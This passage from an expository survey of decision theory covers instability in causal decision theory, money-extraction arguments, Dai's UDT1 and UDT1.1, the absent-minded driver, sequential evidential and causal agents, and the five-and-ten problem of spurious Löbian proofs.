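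Arntzenius, in a 2008 paper, also had the agent deliberate until her probabilities settle, but he and Joyce disagree about whether this changes CDT. Arntzenius considers instability a problem for the theory. He adds the stopping point as a new requirement, along with the principle that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decision. Joyce says the stopping point was part of CDT all along. He also rejects the principle about regret, because an agent in Murder Lesion knows she will regret whatever she does but still has to act. He admits that causal theorists, including Lewis, often wrote as if only the initial probabilities mattered, and he blames their preoccupation with Newcomb's problem, where CDT gives the same answer whatever the probabilities are.

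Both may be right about the theory they have in mind, since nobody had needed to specify at what point the agent should take the probabilities she uses. Egan found a case in which the theory's advice depends on that point.

Step 4 also involves an unstated choice about which proportion to hold fixed. The calculation above held fixed the proportion of shooters who have the lesion, but the agent could instead hold fixed the proportion of people with the lesion who shoot. In an earlier talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), Joyce tried both methods on a version of Murder Lesion with slightly different numbers. The agent ended up 60% likely to shoot under the first method and 40% likely under the second. She was indifferent between the acts in both cases, but Joyce took the final probabilities to measure how strongly she leans towards each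 act. On that reading, she leans towards shooting under the first method and towards refraining under the second. Joyce preferred the second method, but said he had no principled argument against the first.

### Is it really all right to shoot?

Joyce says that shooting is permissible, though many people still think no sensible theory should permit it. He holds this even for a version in which 99.9% of people with the lesion shoot and only 0.1% of people without it do. When deliberation settles, about 99.7% of the agents who go on to shoot will have the lesion and miss, but nearly everyone who refrains passes up a shot that would have hit. These two considerations balance for an agent who has taken all her evidence into account.

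Joyce doesn't trust the intuition against shooting, because psychologists have found that people make stable and predictable mistakes about risk, including a preference for leaving things as they are. He also notes that some people become less comfortable with refraining if Alfred is on his way to murder ten people. These points give reason to doubt the intuition, but they don't show that shooting and refraining are equally good. The main question is whether the agent should judge shooting by the 25% chance of a lesion that she accepts before choosing, or by the 99.7% chance that she will accept once she has chosen to shoot. Skyrms's procedure makes the first figure exact but gives no reason to prefer it.

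Other defenders of CDT question what the agent is choosing between. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions rather than acts. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, similarly treats decision theory as a theory of rational decisions, which can have side effects on the agent's beliefs that don't come from the act itself. If they are right, the instruction "choose the act" doesn't specify what the agent's options are.

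In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* traces the trouble to a general principle that orthodox CDT satisfies. Under this principle, if an agent's choice has no effect on whether a proposition E is true, and two acts are equally rational if E is false, she should rank the acts as she would if E were true. The paper argues that this principle and a few minimal assumptions are enough to produce instability. If so, a causal theorist who wanted to avoid instability altogether would have to reject the principle or one of those assumptions, rather than just change the timing of the calculation.

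### A seller who profits from CDT

Egan's cases rely on intuitions about what the agent should do. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, looked instead for a case in which a CDT agent would lose money it could have kept. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be correct.

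Suppose the buyer's probability that she predicted "no purchase" is p0, that she predicted "box 1" is p1, and that she predicted "box 2" is p2. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted box 1, and likewise for box 2:

- P(money in box 1) = p0 + p2
- P(money in box 2) = p0 + p1

The two probabilities add up to 2p0 + p1 + p2, which equals 1 + p0 because p0 + p1 + p2 = 1. The sum is therefore at least 1, so at least one box must have a 50% chance or better of containing money. By CDT's formula, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, while buying nothing is worth $0, so the buyer will buy a box whatever he believes about the prediction.

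But the box he buys contains money only if the seller made a mistake, which happens 25% of the time, so on average he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An EDT agent expects this loss before choosing, so it doesn't buy. The CDT buyer expects the same loss only after he has paid, because he then knows which box he chose and that it is probably empty.

Causal theorists can't easily reply, as they do about Newcomb's problem, that the set-up rewards irrational people. The buyer can decline to buy and lose nothing, and the seller has an ordinary motive because she makes a profit.

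He can still lose money if he deliberates for longer. If he follows Skyrms's procedure and the two boxes are otherwise alike, he can end up undecided between them, judging each to be 50% likely to contain money and so worth $0.50. On Joyce's view, he may then pick either. He loses money if the seller can foresee his pick and makes money if she can't, so the result depends on how he breaks ties, which CDT doesn't specify.

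### The Monday offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer add a second offer that turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. He knows that he will buy one, and because he isn't making Tuesday's choice now, he assesses it as an outsider would, as an expected loss of $0.25. He therefore pays the $0.20 to avoid it. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

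A causal theorist might say that decisions at different times don't have to be consistent with each other. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to commit itself to one box before the predictor examines it, but would take both boxes afterwards. Few people count this against the theory, because the agent can affect the contents of the box only at the earlier time. EDT has similar reversals when an agent gets to see inside the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that their case is different, because the prediction has already been made by Monday and the buyer learns nothing new about it before Tuesday, so the only change is in which choice he regards as his own.

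### Replies on behalf of CDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several other replies that a causal theorist could make, including that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough. But the buyer always takes a box, so a seller who guesses at random is right half the time, and she can profit from any higher accuracy by adjusting the prize. With 55% accuracy, any prize between $2 and $2.22 makes the buyer expect a gain and gives the seller a profit. People are at least that predictable in some games. One rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it had lost against human opponents, over about 2.2 million rounds. A deterministic program is completely predictable if the seller can read its code.

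A buyer would do better by tossing a coin if the seller couldn't predict how it would land. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the box that looks better, so a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically follows CDT just as faithfully. The seller can also discourage coin tosses by emptying both boxes if she sees one. Tossing then causes a loss, so a CDT buyer goes back to choosing without a coin.

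In *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated*, Solomon appeals to risk aversion, the tendency to value a gamble at less than its average payoff, which can make buying nothing look best. Suppose a buyer treats a 50% chance of a prize as if it were 25%. He values a 50% chance of $3 at $0.75 and won't pay $1 for it. But this much risk aversion wouldn't protect him from a more accurate seller. If she were right 90% of the time, she could raise the prize to $5. He would then value the chance at $1.25 and buy, and she would pay out only $0.50 on average.

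A causal theorist could also say that the case is irrelevant because the theory isn't meant for such situations. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this reply unattractive, because the box sale closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists have long used to argue for their theory.

The most promising repair they discuss drops the assumption that the buyer has a single set of probabilities. He might consider several, including one that makes box 1 probably empty and another that makes box 2 probably empty, and judge each act by the set that is worst for it. Each box then looks like a bad buy, so he declines both. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because under every set of probabilities that gains him $1,000 more than taking one. The repair keeps the verdict that causal theorists care about most but gives up their original formula.

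Another repair is to have the buyer choose a policy for both days on Monday and follow it on Tuesday. Buying nothing on either day is $0.20 better than paying to cancel, whatever the boxes contain, so he no longer pays the $0.20. But he still buys a box when there is only one decision to make, and loses $0.25 on average. The repair also requires a date from which to choose the policy. Suppose a predictor examines an agent on Friday, the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday, and the policy dates from the agent's first decision. If that decision is Saturday's, the agent takes both boxes, but if the agent also had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, it takes only one.

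## Does the rule choose one act or a whole policy?

When the buyer settles on Monday what he will do on both days, he chooses a policy, but CDT's formula scores single acts. The advice "choose whatever has the best consequences" fits both, so a theorist can switch from one to the other without noticing. Wei Dai did this with his own theory, UDT1. For six months he described it as choosing a whole policy, while the algorithm he had written chose only the best act for the input it received.

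### Dai's description and Dai's algorithm

The UDT1 algorithm compares the possible outputs for the input it has received, not whole strategies. Yet when Dai explained how it would handle a problem, he often said that it finds the best overall strategy for the world program and then returns the output that strategy prescribes for its input. He assumed that comparing outputs would produce the best strategy anyway, because the algorithm takes account of how its output is linked to those of other instances of itself.

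In the standard test problems, choosing the best output for each input gives the same result as choosing the best policy, because only one output affects the payoff. In Newcomb's problem the algorithm receives only one input. In Counterfactual Mugging there are two possible inputs, one for each side of the coin, but the payoff depends only on what the algorithm returns when someone asks it for the $100. The results also match if the total payoff is a sum of separate parts, one for each input, because the algorithm can then maximise each part on its own. They can differ only when the value of one output depends on what the algorithm returns for another input.

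In Dai's counterexample, somebody copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

Copy 1 runs UDT1 on the input "1". To score the output A, it has to work out what copy 2 returns if copy 1 returns A. Dai went through the possible answers:

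- Suppose that if copy 1 returns A, copy 2 also returns A. By symmetry, if copy 1 returns B, copy 2 returns B. Both outputs then score $0, although the copies could have had $10 each.
- Suppose instead that if copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B. By symmetry, if copy 1 returns B, copy 2 returns A. Both outputs then score $10, so copy 1 is indifferent and might as well return A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also returns A, so both get nothing.

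Making the algorithm less certain doesn't help. If it assigns the same probability r to the copies choosing differently, whichever option it evaluates, then A and B both score r × $10. They tie for every value of r, and identical programs that break ties by taking the first listed option both return A.

Most people would find the game easy. Copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes B, and each trusts the other to see the same obvious pattern. Dai complained that readers kept explaining how they would choose instead of designing an algorithm that would make the choice. He replied that the problem wasn't meant to be hard, and that he wanted to know whether an algorithm could find the answer just by considering how the copies' outputs are correlated.

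### Scoring every policy

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, does what his verbal description had promised. In McAllister's statement of it, one has to supply an extra item, a set I of policies that the algorithm might be following. The mathematical intuition M also changes, since it now takes a whole policy instead of an input and an output. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Before looking at its input, it computes the expected utility of every policy f, EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where the sum runs over all combinations E of execution histories.
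2. It picks the policy f* with the highest expected utility.
3. On receiving the input X, it returns f*(X).

Steps 1 and 2 don't depend on the input, so an algorithm that remembers f* never has to repeat them. In the game with two copies, there are four policies:

| Policy | Output for "1" | Output for "2" | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | A | A | $0 |
| f2 | B | B | $0 |
| f3 | A | B | $10 |
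| f4 | B | A | $10 |

The policies f3 and f4 tie. Both copies run the same code on the same list, so both choose f3. Each copy then looks up its number, and copy 1 returns A while copy 2 returns B.

UDT1 and UDT1.1 both end in a tie in this game, and the copies of each break the tie in the same way. UDT1's tie is between outputs, so its copies choose the same output and fail, because they need to choose different ones. UDT1.1's tie is between policies, and its copies do well by choosing the same policy.

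UDT1.1 has to compare many more options than UDT1. For an algorithm with 20 possible inputs and two possible outputs, UDT1 compares two outputs, while UDT1.1 compares 2^20 policies, or more than a million. Dai also limited his fix to agents that share their source code and preferences.

### Is it only a matter of breaking ties?

Dai's example ends in a tie, but a tie-breaking rule may not be enough to fix UDT1. One participant in a later discussion suggested that UDT1.1 amounts to UDT1 with such a rule. Slepnev disagreed in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*. He pointed out that if Dai's game is changed so that both copies prefer one of the two winning combinations to the other, the best policy is unique, but UDT1 still has no obvious way to prove what payoff follows if copy 1 returns A.

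He also described two games in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms with two numbered buttons, run the same algorithm and want the same thing.

In the simpler game, Alice and Bob both get $100 if they both press button 1, both get $200 if they both press button 2, and get nothing if they press different buttons. Both matching outcomes are stable, since neither player can gain by switching alone. UDT1 can still find the better one because Alice and Bob have received the same input, so it can prove that if it returns "2" on this input, both press button 2 and get $200.

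In the other game, the experimenter tells Alice and Bob each which button to press, and their instructions may differ. Both get $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is plainly right, but a UDT1 that works by proofs can't show this. Suppose the experimenter tells Alice to press button 1. Her algorithm looks for a proof of a statement such as "if everyone who is told to press button 1 obeys, the payoff is $500". This is hard to prove because Bob may have received the other instruction, and the statement doesn't specify what he does in that case.

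UDT1.1 searches for statements about policies instead. "If everyone obeys every instruction, the payoff is $500" follows directly from the rules. The policy "always press button 1" does worse on average. If independent coin tosses decide the instructions, it pays $500 a quarter of the time, $100 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $175.

The button game is a weaker case against a UDT1 that uses probabilities. Another participant objected that obeying is better unless Alice thinks that her obeying makes Bob less likely to obey. Even then she wouldn't prefer to disobey, because whatever Bob does, she gets at least $100 if she obeys and at most $100 if she disobeys. The two acts tie if she is certain that Bob will do the opposite of what she does. Slepnev answered that he preferred proofs because they separate what theorists know about a decision theory from what they hope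 it will do, and that nobody would know how the probabilistic version behaves until somebody formalised M.

An example from LessWrong's entry on UDT causes trouble for the probabilistic version too. Somebody tosses a coin, shows it to an agent, and asks the agent to choose between $10 and $20. A simulation also determines what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing. UDT1.1 always chooses $20, but UDT1 may choose $10, depending on its prior probabilities. Suppose it treats the other choice as independent of its own and gives a probability q to that choice being $20:

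- choose $20: q × $20
- choose $10: (1 − q) × $10

If q is below one third, UDT1 chooses $10. Its counterpart does the same, so its low estimate of q is correct. Apart from the coin, the game has the same structure as Slepnev's simpler button game, which UDT1 solves. The coin gives the two instances different inputs, so UDT1 can no longer treat their choices as one.

### A mathematical intuition that fits the answer

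McAllister objected that Dai's counterexample doesn't show what it seems to. UDT1's definition doesn't specify M, and there are versions of M with which UDT1 wins the game. His example comes to this:

| Copy | Considers returning | M predicts | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 returns A, 2 returns B | $20 |
| 1 | B | both return B | $0 |
| 2 | A | both return A | $0 |
| 2 | B | 1 returns A, 2 returns B | $20 |

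With this M, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. Each copy takes the other's output as fixed and is right about what it is. McAllister concluded that an agent can do well in Dai's game while still meeting the definition of UDT1, so doing well in the game doesn't require UDT1.1.

Vladimir Nesov thought this was cheating, because McAllister had worked out the winning outputs first and then chosen an M that predicted them. Nesov said one could use the same method to "prove" that some UDT1 agent makes the best choice in any problem, or that some UDT1 agent makes the worst. He took M to be a general procedure that reads the world program and estimates what would follow from each output, so an author who chooses M can't also choose its results for a particular game.

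McAllister then tried to rule out bad versions of M without mentioning which outputs win. He proposed three conditions:

- M is certain about what would follow from each output.
- The agent gets the payoff that M predicts for the output it returns.
- If somebody interfered with the agent and changed its output on one input only, M's prediction for the changed output would be correct.

He checked the cases and found that only two versions of M meet all three conditions in Dai's game. The copies return A and B under one version and B and A under the other, and both versions win. The other versions fail. For example, an M that leads both copies to return A would have to predict $0 for A and $20 for B, but copy 1 would then return B.

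Nesov replied that it was unreasonable to demand certainty. Nothing in the game favours A and B over B and A, so a procedure that reads the world program accurately has no grounds for certainty about either. McAllister thought the author could choose between them using a rule as simple as alphabetical order, but he didn't expect his conditions to work in every game.

The three conditions don't work in the game with $10 and $20. If M assigns probability 1 to the agent choosing $10 however the coin lands, it predicts $10 for choosing $10 and nothing for choosing $20, since the choices for heads and tails would then differ. The agent chooses $10 and gets $10, as predicted, and it would indeed get nothing if somebody changed its choice for heads only. This M meets all three conditions, but the agent gets only half of what it could have had. The conditions exclude any policy that the agent could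 improve by changing one output, but they don't exclude a policy that it could improve only by changing two.

M is a missing step, so the unintended consequence that Dai found depends on how one supplies it. UDT1 fails his game with the symmetrical M he had in mind and succeeds with McAllister's, but only because its author has already coordinated the copies. UDT1.1 does that coordination explicitly within the algorithm, though it too needs an M that can compute what follows from a policy.

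### The absent-minded driver

Economists had met a similar ambiguity before anyone wrote UDT1. In 1997 Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein discussed an absent-minded driver who comes to two junctions on his way home. Turning off at the first leads to a bad neighbourhood, worth 0. Turning off at the second leads home, worth 4. Driving past both leads to a place where he can spend the night, worth 1. The junctions look the same, and when the driver reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Slepnev lists this problem alongside Dai's game as one that UDT covers.

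The driver can't plan to go straight on at the first junction and turn off at the second, because he can't tell them apart. He can plan to continue with some probability p at any junction he reaches. He gets home if he continues once and then turns off, and he passes both junctions if he continues twice, so the plan is worth

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it comes to 4/3.

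Now suppose he sets out with this plan and arrives at a junction. He reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so three in five of his arrivals at a junction are at the first. He decides to maximise his expected utility from here, and reconsiders p.

On one reading, his new p will apply at both junctions. If he is at the first, the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. The total is

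0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to the plan. So he should apparently switch to 1/3. But he already knew he would come to a junction, so he has learned nothing unexpected. And a driver who always uses 1/3 averages only 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 per trip, less than the 4/3 from the plan.

The calculation is wrong because it counts the second junction twice. The value 4p − 3p² already includes what happens if he continues to the second junction, and the term 4 − 3p counts the same event again.

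Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry read the driver's question differently. At a junction he decides only what to do there, so he should hold his behaviour at the other junction fixed. Suppose he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other one. If he is now at the first junction and continues, he will reach the second and average 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. His expected utility from choosing p here is

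0.6 × 2p + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6

The p cancels out, so every probability is equally good and he has no reason to depart from 2/3. No other plan passes this test. If he had planned to continue less often, he would now want to continue for certain, and if more often, he would want to turn off.

All three calculations maximise expected utility, but they differ in whether the driver updates on having reached a junction and whether his choice changes what he does at the other junction. The calculation works if he changes what he does at both junctions without updating, or if he updates and changes what he does at only one. Combining an update with a change at both junctions produces 1/3. UDT1 would reach 2/3 here if its outputs included probabilities of continuing, because it doesn't update and the driver receives the same input at both junctions.

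The driver can use Aumann, Hart and Perry's reading to confirm that his plan is good, but it wouldn't lead him to 2/3 if he had no plan, because he is indifferent between his options once he assumes that number. When a problem has several stable plans, a poor one can pass the same kind of test, as happens when the agent shown a coin settles for $10.

### Evidential and causal agents that act more than once

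The usual formulas for EDT and CDT cover a single choice. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends them to an agent that alternately acts and observes for a fixed number of steps. The agent tries to maximise the total utility of its observations. A hidden state of the world may influence both its observations and its acts, so its acts can be evidence about that state.

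To calculate the value of an act, the agent needs the probability of what it will observe next. EDT says to treat the act as evidence. But by the time the agent has a series of acts ahead of it, there are two things it could use:

- Act-based EDT uses only the next act: P(next observation | history, next act).
- Policy-based EDT also uses everything the agent would do later: P(next observation | history, next act, rest of the policy).

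In both versions the agent adds the utility of the next observation to the value of what follows, averages over the possible observations, and chooses the act with the highest result. Everitt and colleagues describe the difference as "what I do next" versus "the kind of agent I am". When only one act remains, the two versions are identical, so nobody needed to distinguish them while the theory dealt with single choices.

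Choosing one act at a time and choosing a whole policy lead to different choices in a problem about toxoplasmosis. A parasite makes its hosts feel unwell and attracts them to cats. Stroking a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause the infection, but hosts are more likely to do it, so under EDT the agent shouldn't stroke the kitten. In the sequential version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If he doesn't pay, he may later meet a kitten.

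An example with invented numbers shows how the advice can differ. One person in five has the parasite. When they meet a kitten, 90% of infected people stroke it, as do 30% of other people. If the agent stays away from the doctor, he will certainly meet a kitten next week, and he would refuse to stroke it. If he has the parasite, he will suffer 10 units of vague discomfort before the meeting and 10 more afterwards. The doctor charges a fee equivalent to 1 unit, and going to the doctor is not itself evidence of infection.

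Act-based EDT forecasts the coming week from the 20% figure. The expected discomfort before the meeting is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is already more than the fee, so the agent goes to the doctor. Policy-based EDT takes into account straight away that he would refuse to stroke the kitten. The probability that he has the parasite is then

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 3.4%

The expected discomfort over both periods is about 0.7, so he keeps his money. He only knows what he would do; he has not met a kitten or refused anything.

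Everitt and colleagues require such an agent's policy to be time consistent, meaning that each act in it must still be the best one when the moment comes. Without this requirement, the agent might seem able to prevent rain by resolving to do something wildly improbable whenever it rains. Once it is raining, the improbable act usually isn't the best, so a time-consistent agent can't count on performing it. They also require the agent to give every available act a probability above zero, because EDT's conditional probabilities would otherwise be undefined.

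The theories were programmed and run on several problems. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In another, it can look inside the opaque box before choosing.

| Problem | Act-based EDT | Policy-based EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb with a contract | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Signs, takes one box |
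| Newcomb with looking | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't look, takes one box | Indifferent to looking, takes both |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | Sees doctor, doesn't stroke | No doctor, doesn't stroke | Sees doctor, strokes |

The CDT agent signs the contract only if it can do so before the prediction. The fine then makes taking one box the better act, the predictor foresees this, and the agent ends up with about $700,000.

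Policy-based EDT treats the policy as evidence, but unlike UDT1.1, it still updates on what it sees and chooses each act afresh. It therefore avoids looking into the opaque box. If it saw the contents, it would take both boxes, and a good predictor would have left the opaque one empty. Everitt and colleagues consider the winning strategy to be indifference to looking and taking one box. An agent could do this by choosing the best policy at the start and sticking to it.

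### Does CDT have the same problem?

CDT has only one column in the table because act-based and policy-based CDT make the same forecasts, as Everitt and colleagues prove. A causal agent doesn't treat its next act as evidence about the hidden state, and its later acts can't cause earlier observations. The probability of the next observation is therefore the same whether the agent fixes its next act or its entire policy.

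This result is about forecasts. What a causal agent does can still depend on whether it chooses act by act or chooses a whole policy. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's box sale, for instance, the buyer pays the $0.20 only if he chooses act by act. Everitt and colleagues' CDT agent always chooses act by act, because it is required to be time consistent.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Wolfgang Schwarz calls a plan "rationally choosable" if the agent could rationally pick it when all possible plans are on offer, and "rationally implementable" if the agent could rationally do what it prescribes at each point along the way. Schwarz found that, under an attractive form of CDT, a plan can be choosable without being implementable. His example, adapted from Arif Ahmed, is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may also toss a fair coin to decide between one box and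 two. So a causal theorist also has to say whether the theory evaluates plans or acts, even if the two give the same forecasts.

### Later theories that choose single outputs

Dai published his repair in 2010, but theorists didn't always adopt it. Slepnev was mystified that two later theories, Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory and FDT, were based on UDT1 rather than on optimising the whole policy.

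Schwarz's account of FDT supports this complaint. An FDT agent evaluates an act by supposing that a mathematical function returns B for the input X, when in fact it returns A. This supposition concerns only that input. In Dai's game, copy 1 would suppose that the function returns A for "1", and would still need to know what it returns for "2". Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition, so FDT is missing the same step as UDT1. A defender could supply the step in a way that makes the copies succeed, as McAllister did. Alternatively, the agent could suppose that the function is replaced by another, which specifies an output for every input. It would then be comparing policies, and copy 1 would no longer have to guess what copy 2 does.

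## Why can an agent that acts on proofs take five dollars when ten are on offer?

UDT1, UDT1.1 and FDT need a way to work out what would follow from an output that the agent doesn't return. Formal proof is an obvious candidate, and it suggests the simple verbal rule "do whatever you can prove is best".

An agent that follows this rule can take $5 when it could have had $10, even though it has a valid proof that no other action pays more. Decision theorists call this the five-and-ten problem. It is surprising because an agent with a sound proof system never acts on a false belief, so one would expect it to fail only when it found no proof and had to fall back on some other method.

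### Informal versions of the worry

Gary Drescher raised a version of this problem in early discussions of TDT and UDT. Suppose an agent is choosing among numbered acts, where act 1 is worth 1, act 2 is worth 2, and so on. When it considers act 6, it knows that it always maximises utility and that act 7 is worth 7. It concludes that if it chooses act 6, then act 6 must be worth at least 7. By the same reasoning, every act looks at least as good as every other.

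Dai replied that UDT1 isn't programmed to reason like that. To evaluate act 6, it would replace the call to itself in the world program with "return act 6" and find that the payoff is 6. He added that this assumes M works by substitution, which UDT1's definition doesn't require. Yudkowsky compared the problem to a familiar one about the Kennedy assassination. If a reliable source tells you that Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, you conclude that someone else did. But if you ask what would have happened if Oswald hadn't fired, the usual answer is that nobody else would have. The agent has to work out what would happen if it chose act 6, not what it would conclude on learning that it had.

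LessWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10* gives another version, about an agent that takes the action with the highest provable payoff. The agent reasons that it will never take $5, because $10 is more. "I take $5" is therefore false, and an if-then statement with a false condition is true. So "if I take $5, I get a million dollars" is true, and the agent takes $5.

This story cannot happen with a sound proof system. It begins with a proof that the agent will never take $5 and ends with the agent taking $5, so the system would have proved something false. In the version that works, the proof makes $10 look bad rather than making $5 look too good.

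### Löb's theorem

The exact version relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: for any statement S, a formal system that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S.

Peano arithmetic can't even prove "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2", because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove that 1 = 2. This is surprising, since one might expect a sound system to be able to prove "if X is provable, then X" for any statement X.

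To see why the theorem holds, let P be a statement for which the system proves "if P is provable, P is true". Logicians have a standard technique for constructing a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, P is true". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check proofs, so it also proves "L is provable".
2. From L and "L is provable", the system proves P.
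3. So P is provable and, by the assumption about P, true.
4. We have now shown that if L is provable, P is true. But this is just L, and the system can carry out the same reasoning, so it proves L.
5. L is therefore provable, and by the reasoning in steps 1 and 2, so is P.

### How the agent comes to take $5

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that proofs of this kind could be a problem for UDT, and Nesov and another LessWrong participant asked for a formal example. Slepnev supplied one, writing as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. With the names changed a little, his programs are:

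```
def world():
    if agent(find_proof()) == "five":
        return 5
    else:
        return 10

def agent(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof, for some act a and payoff u, that
       "if the agent performs a, world() returns u, and
        if the agent does not perform a, world() returns at most u":
        return a
    else:
        choose in some other way
```

The agent takes an action only when it has a proof that the action yields a particular payoff and that no other action yields more. Another program, `find_proof`, supplies the proof. Slepnev needed this program because a proof can't contain a full copy of itself, but it can refer to a short program that generates it.

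`find_proof` goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds a proof of one particular statement, X:

*If the agent takes $5, the payoff is $5, and if the agent does not take $5, the payoff is at most $5.*

X mentions the agent's response to `find_proof`, and `find_proof` contains X. The trick that lets a program print its own text also makes it possible to write this pair.

X looks false, since the world program pays $10 for anything other than taking $5. But consider what would follow if it were provable:

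1. Suppose X is provable. Then `find_proof` eventually reaches a proof of X and passes it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the proof, finds that it is valid, and takes $5.
3. The world program returns 5, so the part of X about taking $5 is true.
4. "The agent does not take $5" is false, so the part of X that begins with this condition is also true.
5. So if X is provable, X is true.
6. This reasoning uses only the text of the programs and basic facts about proofs, so the formal system can carry it out. It therefore proves "if X is provable, X is true".
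7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves X.
8. `find_proof` finds the proof, and the agent takes $5.

The proof of X is a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that makes a bad act look best and exists only because the agent acts on it. X is true, so proving it doesn't make the proof system unsound. One reader of Slepnev's post raised that objection, then withdrew it. The system also proves "if the agent takes $10, the payoff is $10", which follows from the text of the world program. Together with X, this implies that the agent doesn't take $10, which is also true.

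The agent mistakenly treats an if-then statement of logic as a counterfactual. "If I don't take $5, I get at most $5" is true because the agent takes $5, regardless of what it would have received otherwise. Someone applying the verbal rule would never make this mistake, because she would look at the world program and see the $10.

Whoever writes `find_proof` could make the agent perform any act by changing X, while giving it only valid proofs. Nesov noted that `find_proof` differs from an ordinary search only in ignoring honest proofs, which he called "motivated skepticism". This selective search still finds the proof it is looking for, because the agent's acting on the result ensures that the proof exists.

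### An agent that does its own searching

The agent can take the $5 even if nobody selects which proofs it sees. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that seems biased towards taking the $10. The world program returns whatever amount the agent takes. The agent spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

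The proof from the actual payoffs gives x = 5 and y = 10, which doesn't lead the agent to take $5. But suppose the agent could prove the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing". If it searched for long enough, it would find the proof and take $5. The statement would then be true, since "I take $10" would be false. This argument shows that the statement is true if it is provable, and because the argument can itself be formally proved, Löb's theorem implies that the statement is provable. The agent therefore takes $5. More time to think doesn't help, because a long search lets the agent find the spurious proof.

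Demski and Garrabrant compare the agent to a person who knows that she will take $10. If she imagines taking $5, she may conclude something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind. This does her no harm, because she still sees that taking $5 is worse. The agent has an equally absurd belief about taking $10, and since it never takes $10, it never finds out what would happen.

### How the order of search decides the act

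Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes $10 by default and needs a proof only to take $5. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof about the results of its actions, then takes the better action. If this agent tries short proofs first, it takes $10, because the non-spurious proofs are very short.

But these proofs are short only because the world program is simple. Slepnev imagined adding a long calculation to the branch that pays $10, just before it returns 10. An honest proof about that branch must now include the whole calculation, while the spurious proof doesn't need to cover the branch at all. Suppose the honest proof takes 100 lines and the spurious one 5,000. If the calculation adds a million lines to the honest proof, the spurious proof becomes the shorter one. An agent that starts with the acts that probably have short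 proofs, which seems a harmless way to save time, may then take $5. If the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, taking $5 would be the right choice, but the same agent might still make it because of a spurious proof.

Slepnev claimed only that this may happen. Another participant asked whether any world program would guarantee it for an agent that goes through proofs in order of length, and Slepnev said he didn't know. Someone else tried several times to prove it, but Slepnev questioned one step after another. Using Löb's theorem requires showing that the agent would act on the spurious proof if it existed. This is easy with `find_proof`, which looks only for that proof, but an agent that accepts any suitable proof might find a different one first.

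Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out exactly how the search order affects a simpler agent in *UDT with Known Search Order*. For each act, this agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and stores the first one for which Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent performs this act, the world program returns this payoff". It then performs the act with the highest stored payoff. It has a halting oracle, so it never misses a proof.

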